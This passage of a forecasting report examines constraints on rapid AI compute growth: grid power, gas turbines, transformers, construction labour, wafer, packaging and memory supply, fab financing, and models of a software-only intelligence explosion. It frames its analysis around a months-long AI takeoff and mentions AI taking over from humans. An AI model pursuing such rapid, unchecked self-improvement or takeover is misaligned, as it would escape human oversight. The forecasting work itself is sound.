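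Every large grid connection also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls the flow of electricity and cuts it off when something fails. At Abilene, the one-gigawatt substation for this equipment was unfinished in September 2025 and did not look complete until July 2026. Manufacturers of transformers and switchgear are wary of building more factories, because a factory takes decades to pay for itself and demand for AI might not last that long. China dominates production of both high-voltage transformers and switchgear, so American developers can't rely on domestic factories alone.

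Many developers avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site. Gas plants are fairly quick to build and can run day and night. At least three of Stargate's seven American sites use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Abilene started with its own gas turbines and added grid power later. SpaceXAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Diesel generators are even easier to install, but American air pollution rules effectively limit them to emergencies.

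Solar power is slower to build at this scale. A site that used only solar would need four to seven gigawatts of panels for each gigawatt of steady power, plus batteries. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a hypothetical solar-only site where 30,000 workers install panels across 20,000 acres, although panels on simpler fixed mounts would need far fewer people and less land.

Gas turbines are in short supply too. The three largest makers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines over five years, or 20 a year, to all their customers. Epoch expected American AI data centres to grow from about 5 gigawatts in 2025 to between 20 and 30 by late 2027. Powering all of that growth with new turbines would take about 40% to 60% of two years' production. The makers could expand, but many are wary because they built too many factories in the early 2000s and demand collapsed.

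AI companies can afford to pay a lot more for generating equipment. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs $30 billion for the computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Generating equipment is about 7% of the total, or $3 billion. If the computing hardware becomes worthless after three years, leaving it idle costs about $830 million a month. Paying twice as much for generation would therefore be worthwhile if it brought the power online four months sooner, but this depends on whether any supplier can deliver faster for more money.

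Construction workers are another constraint. The Abilene site employed over 5,000 people for 1.2 gigawatts of total capacity, so building 100 gigawatts at once the same way would take about 417,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, most of whom already have other work. Higher pay would attract more people to data centres, but workers need time to train.

Local and state decisions can also stop a project. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres, and some residents oppose the Stargate site in Michigan. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. The pause mainly affects projects without a grid connection. Abilene's large substation already looked complete when the pause began, and the Shackelford County site plans to run on its own gas plant. Many of the projects without a connection would not have opened for at least a year anyway, so the effect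 on compute might appear only in 2027 or 2028. If the pause lasts, more developers in Texas will probably choose on-site gas, which would increase demand for turbines.

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit AI training before chip production did. It thought a developer could get much more power by building new plants, but only with three to five years' notice. At one gigawatt, developers have since been faster. Abilene's gas plant looked complete 22 months after land clearing began, and SpaceXAI connected the first turbines for Colossus 2 within eight months. A developer that wanted tens of gigawatts would still have to compete with everyone else for turbines, transformers and workers.

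### Whether chips waited for power in 2026

The best evidence that AI data centres had to wait for power comes from Prometheus, where Meta houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from the end of August 2026. Four of the six southern tents were giving off heat, and the gas plant next to them was running about 69% of its turbine capacity. Another 12 tents to the north looked finished but had no power. No turbines were running at the northern gas plant when a drone filmed it on 19 August.

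Epoch expected six of those northern tents to get power by the end of November. The other six may have to wait until July 2028 for a third gas plant, although Epoch calls this date conservative. The video can't show whether the dark tents contained chips. Meta had a strong reason to send any chips to another site that could use them immediately, so the wait for power may have delayed the tents without leaving many chips idle.

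Hyperion seems to show the opposite. Epoch expects the site to have enough power for a 1.8-gigawatt load in December 2026, about 13 months before the data centre opens. Two buildings had roofs in April, so by Epoch's usual 150-day rule they could have opened in September. Meta may be waiting for newer chips. But Epoch assumes that the data centre will open when three gas turbines, which it thinks are for backup, are completed. If Meta won't run the site without backup power, then a lack of power is delaying Hyperion too.

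Abilene is better evidence that power was ready first. Its gas plant looked complete in March 2026 and its large substation in July, but workers were still fitting out Buildings 5 to 8 at the end of July. By then the delay came from the interiors, the chips or the installation work. At Colossus 2, cooling and power were nearly matched by June, when Epoch estimated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of computing equipment and enough electricity for 900.

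The worldwide figures don't show whether a power shortage is keeping chips idle. Ordinary delivery and installation could explain why 4 to 8 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, even if every building had power. A serious power shortage would make this backlog grow, unless buyers foresaw the shortage and ordered fewer chips.

In a takeoff of a few months, the most useful sites would be those lacking only one of these things. Colossus 2 added about 700 megawatts in the eight months after its first cluster started, because cooling and turbines were already arriving. A developer could also take over someone else's half-built site. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene, Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 megawatts, but Epoch doesn't expect the first chips there to run until September 2027.

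## How fast chip production can grow

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is very fast for a manufacturing industry. At that rate, it would rise by only about 60% over a six-month takeoff. Faster growth depends on how quickly manufacturers can expand, and the obstacles differ at each step of chipmaking.

### The stock and what the world adds to it

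The compute stock has grown faster than quarterly sales. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, but this average still reflects the surge in production in 2023. Additions to the stock now double every nine months, and if that continues, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate. The table starts from 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, two thirds of which were added that year, and does not account for retired chips.

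| Year | Added, in H100e | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 million | 16 million | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 27 million | 43 million | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 67 million | 109 million | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 167 million | 276 million | 2.5-fold |

The stock's growth can therefore fall from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold without any further slowdown in production. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated one-year growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, which fits this pattern.

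Production growth clearly slowed after 2023, but it is uncertain whether it has slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it has, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Google's chips show no lull, though the evidence covers only one quarter and one supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. A further slowdown would look much more likely if growth stayed low once the figures included Rubin sales.

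### More chips and better chips

The share of compute growth that comes from selling more chips, rather than faster ones, varies a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 466,000 a year later, or 2.7 times as many. The average chip was also 2.2 times as fast, because the H100 was replacing the A100. As a result, Nvidia sold 5.8 times as much compute.

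Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, the number of chips again rose 2.7-fold, but the compute rose only 2.4-fold, so all of the growth came from selling more chips. Most of Nvidia's sales were already H100s or similar chips, so there was little left to gain from the new generation. A quarter of the chips it sold in the later period were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American limits on exports to China. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e.

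Google's recent increase also came mostly from higher chip volume. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, roughly 800,000 in all, and the average chip was about 20% faster.

Over longer periods, better chips matter a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, a 2016 chip, at 5.5 times the price. Performance per chip therefore grew about 80% a year. But some of that growth came from putting more silicon in each chip and from calculating with fewer bits per number, so the computing power from each wafer has grown more slowly.

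Counting wafers is the best way to separate the two causes. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components add up to 2.5 million leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. AI's share was about the same in both years, but the compute added to the stock rose 2.7-fold, so each wafer used for AI must have yielded about 75% more compute. A Blackwell die is only about 25% faster than an H100 die, so much of the gain came from elsewhere. Some of it was probably a one-time gain from Nvidia selling fewer H20s, which use as much silicon as an H100 but provide much less compute.

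H100e also understates how much newer chips help with some kinds of work. Epoch AI found that in the year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI on long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The agentic inference measure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

### AI's share of the world's wafers

In an online discussion, apparently in late 2024 or early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI's compute grew so quickly only because AI took chip-making capacity from other products. Another participant had said that hardware production always grew more slowly than algorithms improved, so past AI progress already reflected the slower growth. Greenblatt replied that it had not affected AI yet. Each AI company's spending on hardware had risen three- to fourfold a year, while chip manufacturing had expanded far more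 slowly. AI made up the difference by using a rising share of manufacturing capacity, which he put at about 20% of TSMC's volume.

If the trend continued, he said, AI would need more than 100% of TSMC's volume by 2027. He used this to show that the trend had to break. By around 2030 at the latest, either AI companies' hardware spending would have to grow more slowly or TSMC would have to expand much faster than usual.

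AI's share has risen far less than this trend would imply. To get from 20% to 100% in two years, it would have to more than double each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 11% of leading-edge wafers in both 2024 and 2025. This measure is narrower than Greenblatt's because it leaves out Huawei and the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need.

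TSMC's revenue is a broader measure because it includes packaging. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts AI at 15% of TSMC's $88 billion revenue in 2024. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its AI chip revenue would grow by 55% to 60% a year between 2024 and 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate, AI would bring in about $32 billion in 2026, a little under a fifth of the roughly $175 billion TSMC expects. The true share may be higher, because TSMC has since said that AI demand is stronger than it expected. But even high-performance computing, a wider category that includes AI, made up only 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports.

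Epoch's wafer estimates end in 2025, but we can roughly project them to 2026. If the amount of compute added grows 2.5-fold and each wafer yields 30% more compute, AI needs 1.9 times as many wafers. If the total supply of leading-edge wafers grows by 40%, AI's share rises from 12% in 2025 to about 16% in 2026. Dylan Patel expects more new data centre capacity than Epoch's figures imply, and on his numbers, the share would be around a third. In either case, AI would have to at least triple its share in one year to use all of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2027.

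The forecast looks wrong partly because TSMC expanded faster than before. It expects revenue to grow 44% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% a year in 2023 and 2024. Each wafer also yielded more compute, and much of the extra spending on AI chips went to memory. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

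Greenblatt's reasoning still holds over a longer period. The next table assumes that AI used 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, that the amount of compute added keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, and that compute per wafer rises 30% a year.

| Yearly growth in leading-edge wafers | AI's share in 2027 | AI needs about half | AI needs more than all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 2028 | 2030 |
| 40% | 23% | 2030 | 2032 |
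| 50% | 20% | 2031 | 2034 |

The dates depend heavily on how fast compute per wafer grows. With 50% more compute per wafer and 40% more wafers each year, AI would not need all the wafers until after 2035. But growth would probably slow well before then, because phone makers and other customers will pay to keep some of the supply.

A shortage could come sooner for the 3-nanometre manufacturing process. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel cites Dylan Patel's earlier estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers made with this process. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts of AI compute in 2027, which would take 2.75 million of these wafers if all of it needed as many per gigawatt as Rubin. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 suggests it was making roughly 2.4 to 2.6 million a year. Some of the new chips will use other processes, and TSMC's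 output is rising, but AI could still take most of its 3-nanometre wafers.

### How quickly each input has grown

The supplies of leading-edge wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) all grew more slowly in 2025 than the compute of the finished chips.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5-fold |
| CoWoS packaging, average wafers per month | 26,000 | 54,000 | 2.1-fold |
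| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Compute added to the world's stock | | | 2.7-fold |

The HBM figures are in dollars, so price changes affect them. Better chip designs can get more computing power from a limited supply of any of these inputs, but each step has its own limit on expansion.

### Lithography

A fab prints circuits onto wafers with light. For the finest layers it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. Dylan Patel expects about 100 a year by 2030, which is growth of roughly 15% a year.

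Printing capacity can grow faster than ASML's yearly output because fabs keep the machines for many years, so each year's deliveries add to the existing stock, as with compute. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the equipment to produce a gigawatt of AI compute every year costs $3 billion to $4 billion, and Dylan Patel prices an EUV machine at about $400 million. If EUV accounts for a third of the equipment cost, each gigawatt of yearly output needs about three machines. A hundred new machines could then raise the world's yearly output by about 33 gigawatts if they all went to AI, but fabs also need them for phone chips and ordinary memory.

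One reason it is hard to make more EUV machines is their mirrors. Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so the machines have to focus it with extremely precise mirrors made by the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel says that earlier in 2026 people at Zeiss didn't think they would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. They now accept that figure, although he thinks demand for AI would justify more.

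Epoch estimates that chip makers wait 12 to 18 months for new equipment after ordering it. ASML's next generation of lithography machines, called High-NA EUV, can print finer patterns, but TSMC doesn't plan to start using them until 2030.

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC has about 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, so its plans largely determine the supply of wafers. *台积电法说会* (张 2026) reports on its managers' October 2026 call with investors. Over the next few years, TSMC will build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. It has just added a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan to its plans and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona fab is finished, and workers are installing the machines. Production there should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned but still nine months to a year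 after the October call.

The newest process, 2 nanometres, will grow sooner. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC expects to double its yearly 2-nanometre output in 2027. The starting base is small, as 2-nanometre wafers made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's head, said that demand was still far above supply. He said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

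TSMC has little idle capacity. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its managers attributed part of a rise in profit margins to fuller use of its fabs. However, most leading-edge wafers still go to products other than AI chips, so an AI chip designer could get more wafers from existing fabs by outbidding a phone maker. Epoch AI therefore considers logic to have been a softer constraint than packaging or memory in 2024 and 2025. It expects outbidding other buyers to become harder as Rubin and other new chips move to the 3-nanometre process.

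TSMC is also spending more on future capacity. In January 2026 it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July, well above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to reach the new range, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. Most of this money will pay for capacity that produces wafers in 2028 or later.

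### Advanced packaging

AI chips need TSMC's CoWoS packaging process because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic and the memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four largest AI chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and Epoch AI thinks packaging was the main limit on AI chip production then.

Packaging capacity then grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI. Packaging doesn't need the finest lithography, so its capacity is easier to expand than a leading-edge fab's. The shortage had eased by late 2025, but the four designers still took 80% to 85% of supply, so they can gain little more by taking other buyers' share.

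The same estimates put capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If TSMC adds capacity steadily through the year, the 2026 average will be about 60% higher than in 2025. For the compute of new AI chips to grow 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer would then have to hold about 60% more compute, or other companies would have to package some of the chips. Intel offers a rival process called EMIB. According to a machine-translated transcript, StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC said in July that packaging capacity was still in short supply and that competitors' capacity would help its own wafer sales.

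TSMC is also developing packages with nine and 14 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, up from five times for its largest current packages. A larger package can hold more silicon and memory, but fewer fit on each wafer, so larger packages do not necessarily increase the compute per packaging wafer.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI thinks memory has been the main bottleneck since 2025, partly because newer chips use so much of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in an H200. Epoch estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

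American chip designers got some of the extra high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they needed in 2025 because Chinese buyers lost access to it. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, before new American export controls closed that market. By the second half of 2025, the four largest American designers were buying nearly all the world's HBM, so no other large buyers remain to outbid.

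Memory makers could still switch some production from ordinary memory to HBM. In the last quarter of 2024, HBM brought in only 40% of SK Hynix's revenue from DRAM, the type of memory also used in phones and computers. But switching requires equipment for stacking and testing, and it leaves less memory for other buyers. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips will need about 170,000 DRAM wafers, three times the number of 3-nanometre wafers it will need.

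In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three suppliers had practically sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030. Customers who expect a long shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices, so SK Hynix benefits from this forecast, but it also knows its own construction plans and its customers' orders better than outsiders do. A sharp fall in AI spending would still end the shortage sooner.

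### Why more money does not bring chips at once

Even a buyer with unlimited money would have to wait for its chips to be made. A leading-edge wafer typically spends three months or more in the fab, where it goes through hundreds of steps. According to Epoch AI, turning a finished wafer into AI chips ready for sale takes about ten weeks. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight. So even when a fab has room, chips from a wafer it starts today take about six months to be ready for sale. In a six-month takeoff, nearly all the new chips would come from wafers that fabs had started before the takeoff began.

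Existing inventories could help a little. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, mostly meant for China. Those chips would have added about 4% to the world's compute. Nvidia also held $8.8 billion of unfinished chips and parts in January 2026, and a rush order might get some of these through packaging sooner.

A company that wants more capacity has to build a cleanroom, a sealed space where the air has almost no dust, then fill it with machines from many suppliers. It can't start normal production if one kind of machine is missing. New production lines also start with a lower yield (the share of chips that work). Engineers spend months raising the yield by making wafers, finding the faults and adjusting the process. Mistakes late in production are especially expensive because failed packaging can ruin both the logic chip and the memory attached to it.

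Like the makers of turbines and transformers, chip manufacturers worry about building too much. A fab costs tens of billions of dollars and has to stay busy for years to repay that, while an AI company can cut its orders within months. Zavier Wong, an analyst at eToro, told AFP that "chipmakers would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). He said AI labs might slow the development of new models, which several of their leaders had recently called for. TSMC showed some of this caution in October, when it raised its sales forecast but left its planned investment for the year unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

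### Whether AI companies could pay for the fabs

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Romeo Dean and Dwarkesh Patel argue that fabs are cheap compared with what AI companies already spend. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years in its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes and in packaging. Nvidia earned about $100 billion in 2025, enough to cover TSMC's last three years of investment. If TSMC's equipment lost all its value over five years, Nvidia's 20% share of capacity accounted for about $6 billion of depreciation in a year, and Nvidia turned that capacity into $200 billion of revenue. Dean and Patel call this gap a "fab capex overhang" and say that Nvidia could pay for entire new fabs.

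Dwarkesh Patel took the argument further in the 2026 interview with Dylan Patel. With buildings and cleanrooms included, he estimated that $6 billion would pay for enough fab capacity to produce a gigawatt of AI compute every year. He assumed that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. After five years, the first gigawatt has worked for five years, the second for four, and so on:

> (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

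Even if half of this revenue went to other companies, the rest would be more than 100 times the investment in fabs. The assumed $100 billion is generous, since Dylan Patel puts Anthropic's highest revenue so far at about $50 billion per gigawatt, but halving the revenue still leaves a ratio of about 60. The comparison also excludes the much larger cost of the data centres and electricity, which buyers would have to pay before they earned anything.

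Dylan Patel agrees that money would eventually expand production, but he expects the supply chain to react slowly. An AI company's demand reaches Nvidia first, then TSMC, then ASML and finally suppliers such as Zeiss, and each wants to be sure the demand will last before it expands. He thinks giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would make a difference. But the buyer would have to do the same for every company whose parts might run short, and he doesn't expect that to happen before 2029. He estimates that AI investment will reach about $2 trillion in 2027 while the leading labs' revenue will be in the hundreds of billions, leaving them no spare cash to fund their suppliers' suppliers.

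Large customers have reportedly tried a version of the plan already, offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. These offers support Dean and Patel's claim that buyers can afford the plan, and show that buyers can offer the money years before a shortage ends, though the offers may be too recent to have much effect.

Cash doesn't limit how fast TSMC expands. The company made a profit of about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after spending $13.8 billion on new capacity, and it still plans to pay what it calls attractive dividends. A buyer could help more by taking on the risk of falling demand than by supplying cash, for instance by promising to pay for wafers even if it no longer wants them. That might persuade TSMC and its suppliers to order more machines right away, but those orders would still take two years or more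 to raise output.

Greenblatt thought expanding fabs tenfold would require AI to produce far more than $1 trillion of economic value a year. He doubted that AI would produce that much long before it could take over from humans. Spending has since passed $1 trillion a year, by Dylan Patel's count, although the labs' revenue is still well below that. Dwarkesh Patel's figure of $6 billion in fabs and equipment per gigawatt makes a large expansion look more affordable than Greenblatt expected. At that rate, raising yearly output by another 50 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion, roughly five times what TSMC is investing in 2026.

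Even Dylan Patel, who is very optimistic about demand, expects slower growth in physical output. He forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 (67% more) and about 70 in 2028 (40% more). For compute additions to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, new chips would have to do 1.5 times as much computation per watt in 2027 as in 2026, and 1.8 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. The GB200 does about 1.75 times as much computation per watt as the H100, and that gain took about two years. If later chips improved at the same pace, compute additions would grow about 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.9-fold in 2028.

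## Whether AI could improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips

At recent growth rates, the world's compute stock rises by 60% to 70% in six months. Some researchers think AI could improve far more than that in six months with no new chips, because AI systems would take over the research that improves AI algorithms. If such a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, much of a takeoff could happen before the developer needed anyone else's chips. The main reason to doubt it is that research on algorithms also needs compute to run experiments.

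### How automated research would feed on itself

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the argument roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do all the work of AI software research, from choosing ideas to writing code and interpreting results.
2. The developer runs many copies, which gives it far more research labour than its human staff.
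3. The extra labour improves algorithms faster.
4. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, or smarter ones, which do still more research.

Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI to match human researchers might take thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do as much work as a few thousand people.

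Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers have doubled the efficiency of AI software about every six months. They guess that abundant automated labour would shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

The argument starts from complete automation, but AI will probably learn to do most research tasks before it can do all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this earlier stage, assuming that some tasks are beyond a given AI, however many copies work on them. Simpler models treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how far one task can make up for another, unlimited copies of an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold. The limit would be about 370-fold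 if the AI could do 90% of the tasks.

### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of its algorithm. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling needs more papers because researchers find the easy improvements first. In the table, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case and 1.5 times as many in the other.

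| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of the number of AIs requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. If it requires one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings together take only eight months. In practice, progress would stop before it became infinite, because there is a limit to what any algorithm can get out of a fixed set of chips.

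Outside the toy example, the outcome depends on the return to research, *r*. This is the number of times software doubles in efficiency, or improves by an equivalent amount, when the total research ever done doubles once. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and twice as much labour is available to do it:

> Time for the next doubling = time for this doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

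Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling takes a month.

Estimates of *r* from past data are close to 1, but very uncertain. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 1.6 for learning to play games from less data. They raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' compute also grew every year during the period the data covers.

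Training time could slow the process too, because an AI can't help with research until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, the developer might train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. That would delay an explosion without preventing it, but three months is half of a six-month takeoff.

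Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the process with compute held constant. Besides *r*, their inputs include the initial speed-up from automated researchers, the losses when many of them work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

### How much experiments could hold research back

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they test it on chips. A million automated researchers sharing today's experiment compute might spend most of their time waiting for results. These researchers would also run on chips, so with a fixed stock, each one added would leave slightly fewer chips for experiments.

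Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, expresses this objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

> Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, or the speed at which algorithms improve. L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and *a* is the weight on labour. ρ (rho) describes how well labour can replace compute. Suppose L and K both start at 1 and *a* is 0.5, so Y is also 1. If ρ is negative and only labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 16 when ρ is −0.25. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

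| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

People who disagree about a software-only explosion are therefore largely disagreeing about ρ. Changing ρ from −0.25 to zero makes little difference to research output with ten times the labour, but raises it 70-fold with a million times the labour. Once research output nears a ceiling, progress slows, because each improvement takes more research than the last. But with a ceiling of 16 times today's output, the first year could still bring more than a decade of progress at today's rate.

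The ceiling on output rises in proportion to experiment compute, K. If ρ is −0.25, unlimited labour raises output to 16 times today's level with today's experiment compute, and to 32 times with twice as much compute. So a developer with plenty of AI researchers would still gain a lot by taking over more chips or by moving some of its chips from serving customers to running experiments.

Epoch AI made the objection using a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Davidson says estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

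The ceiling also depends on the weight *a*, which nobody has measured well. If ρ is −0.25, the ceiling is about 4 when *a* is 0.3 and about 120 when *a* is 0.7. A reader made a similar point in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He imagined a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker named Bob. If Bob used the formula with his own situation as the starting point, he would wrongly conclude that billions of superintelligences could barely improve on his work. Using the formula today could lead to the same mistake if labs already have much more compute than their researchers can use well.

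### Evidence from four AI companies

The only direct estimate of how well labour replaces compute in AI research has two versions, which contradict each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on staff, wages, compute and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

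Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should respond by using a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices:

> ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

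The slope σ (sigma) is called the elasticity of substitution. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ above 1 means that ρ is positive and there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which gives a ρ of about 0.6. If this estimate is right, a shortage of experiment compute would not stop a software-only explosion, although diminishing returns still could.

Whitfill and Wu then counted large experiments instead of raw compute. The biggest training runs grew quickly between 2014 and 2024, so an experiment close to that size became more expensive even as the price of each operation fell. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so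 much easier that progress would speed up even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption most weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit of that version is weaker evidence than it seems.

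The ratio may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it probably changed as the companies grew.

The estimate of 2.58 based on raw compute also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, so there would be a ceiling, but at roughly 300 times today's output.

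Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

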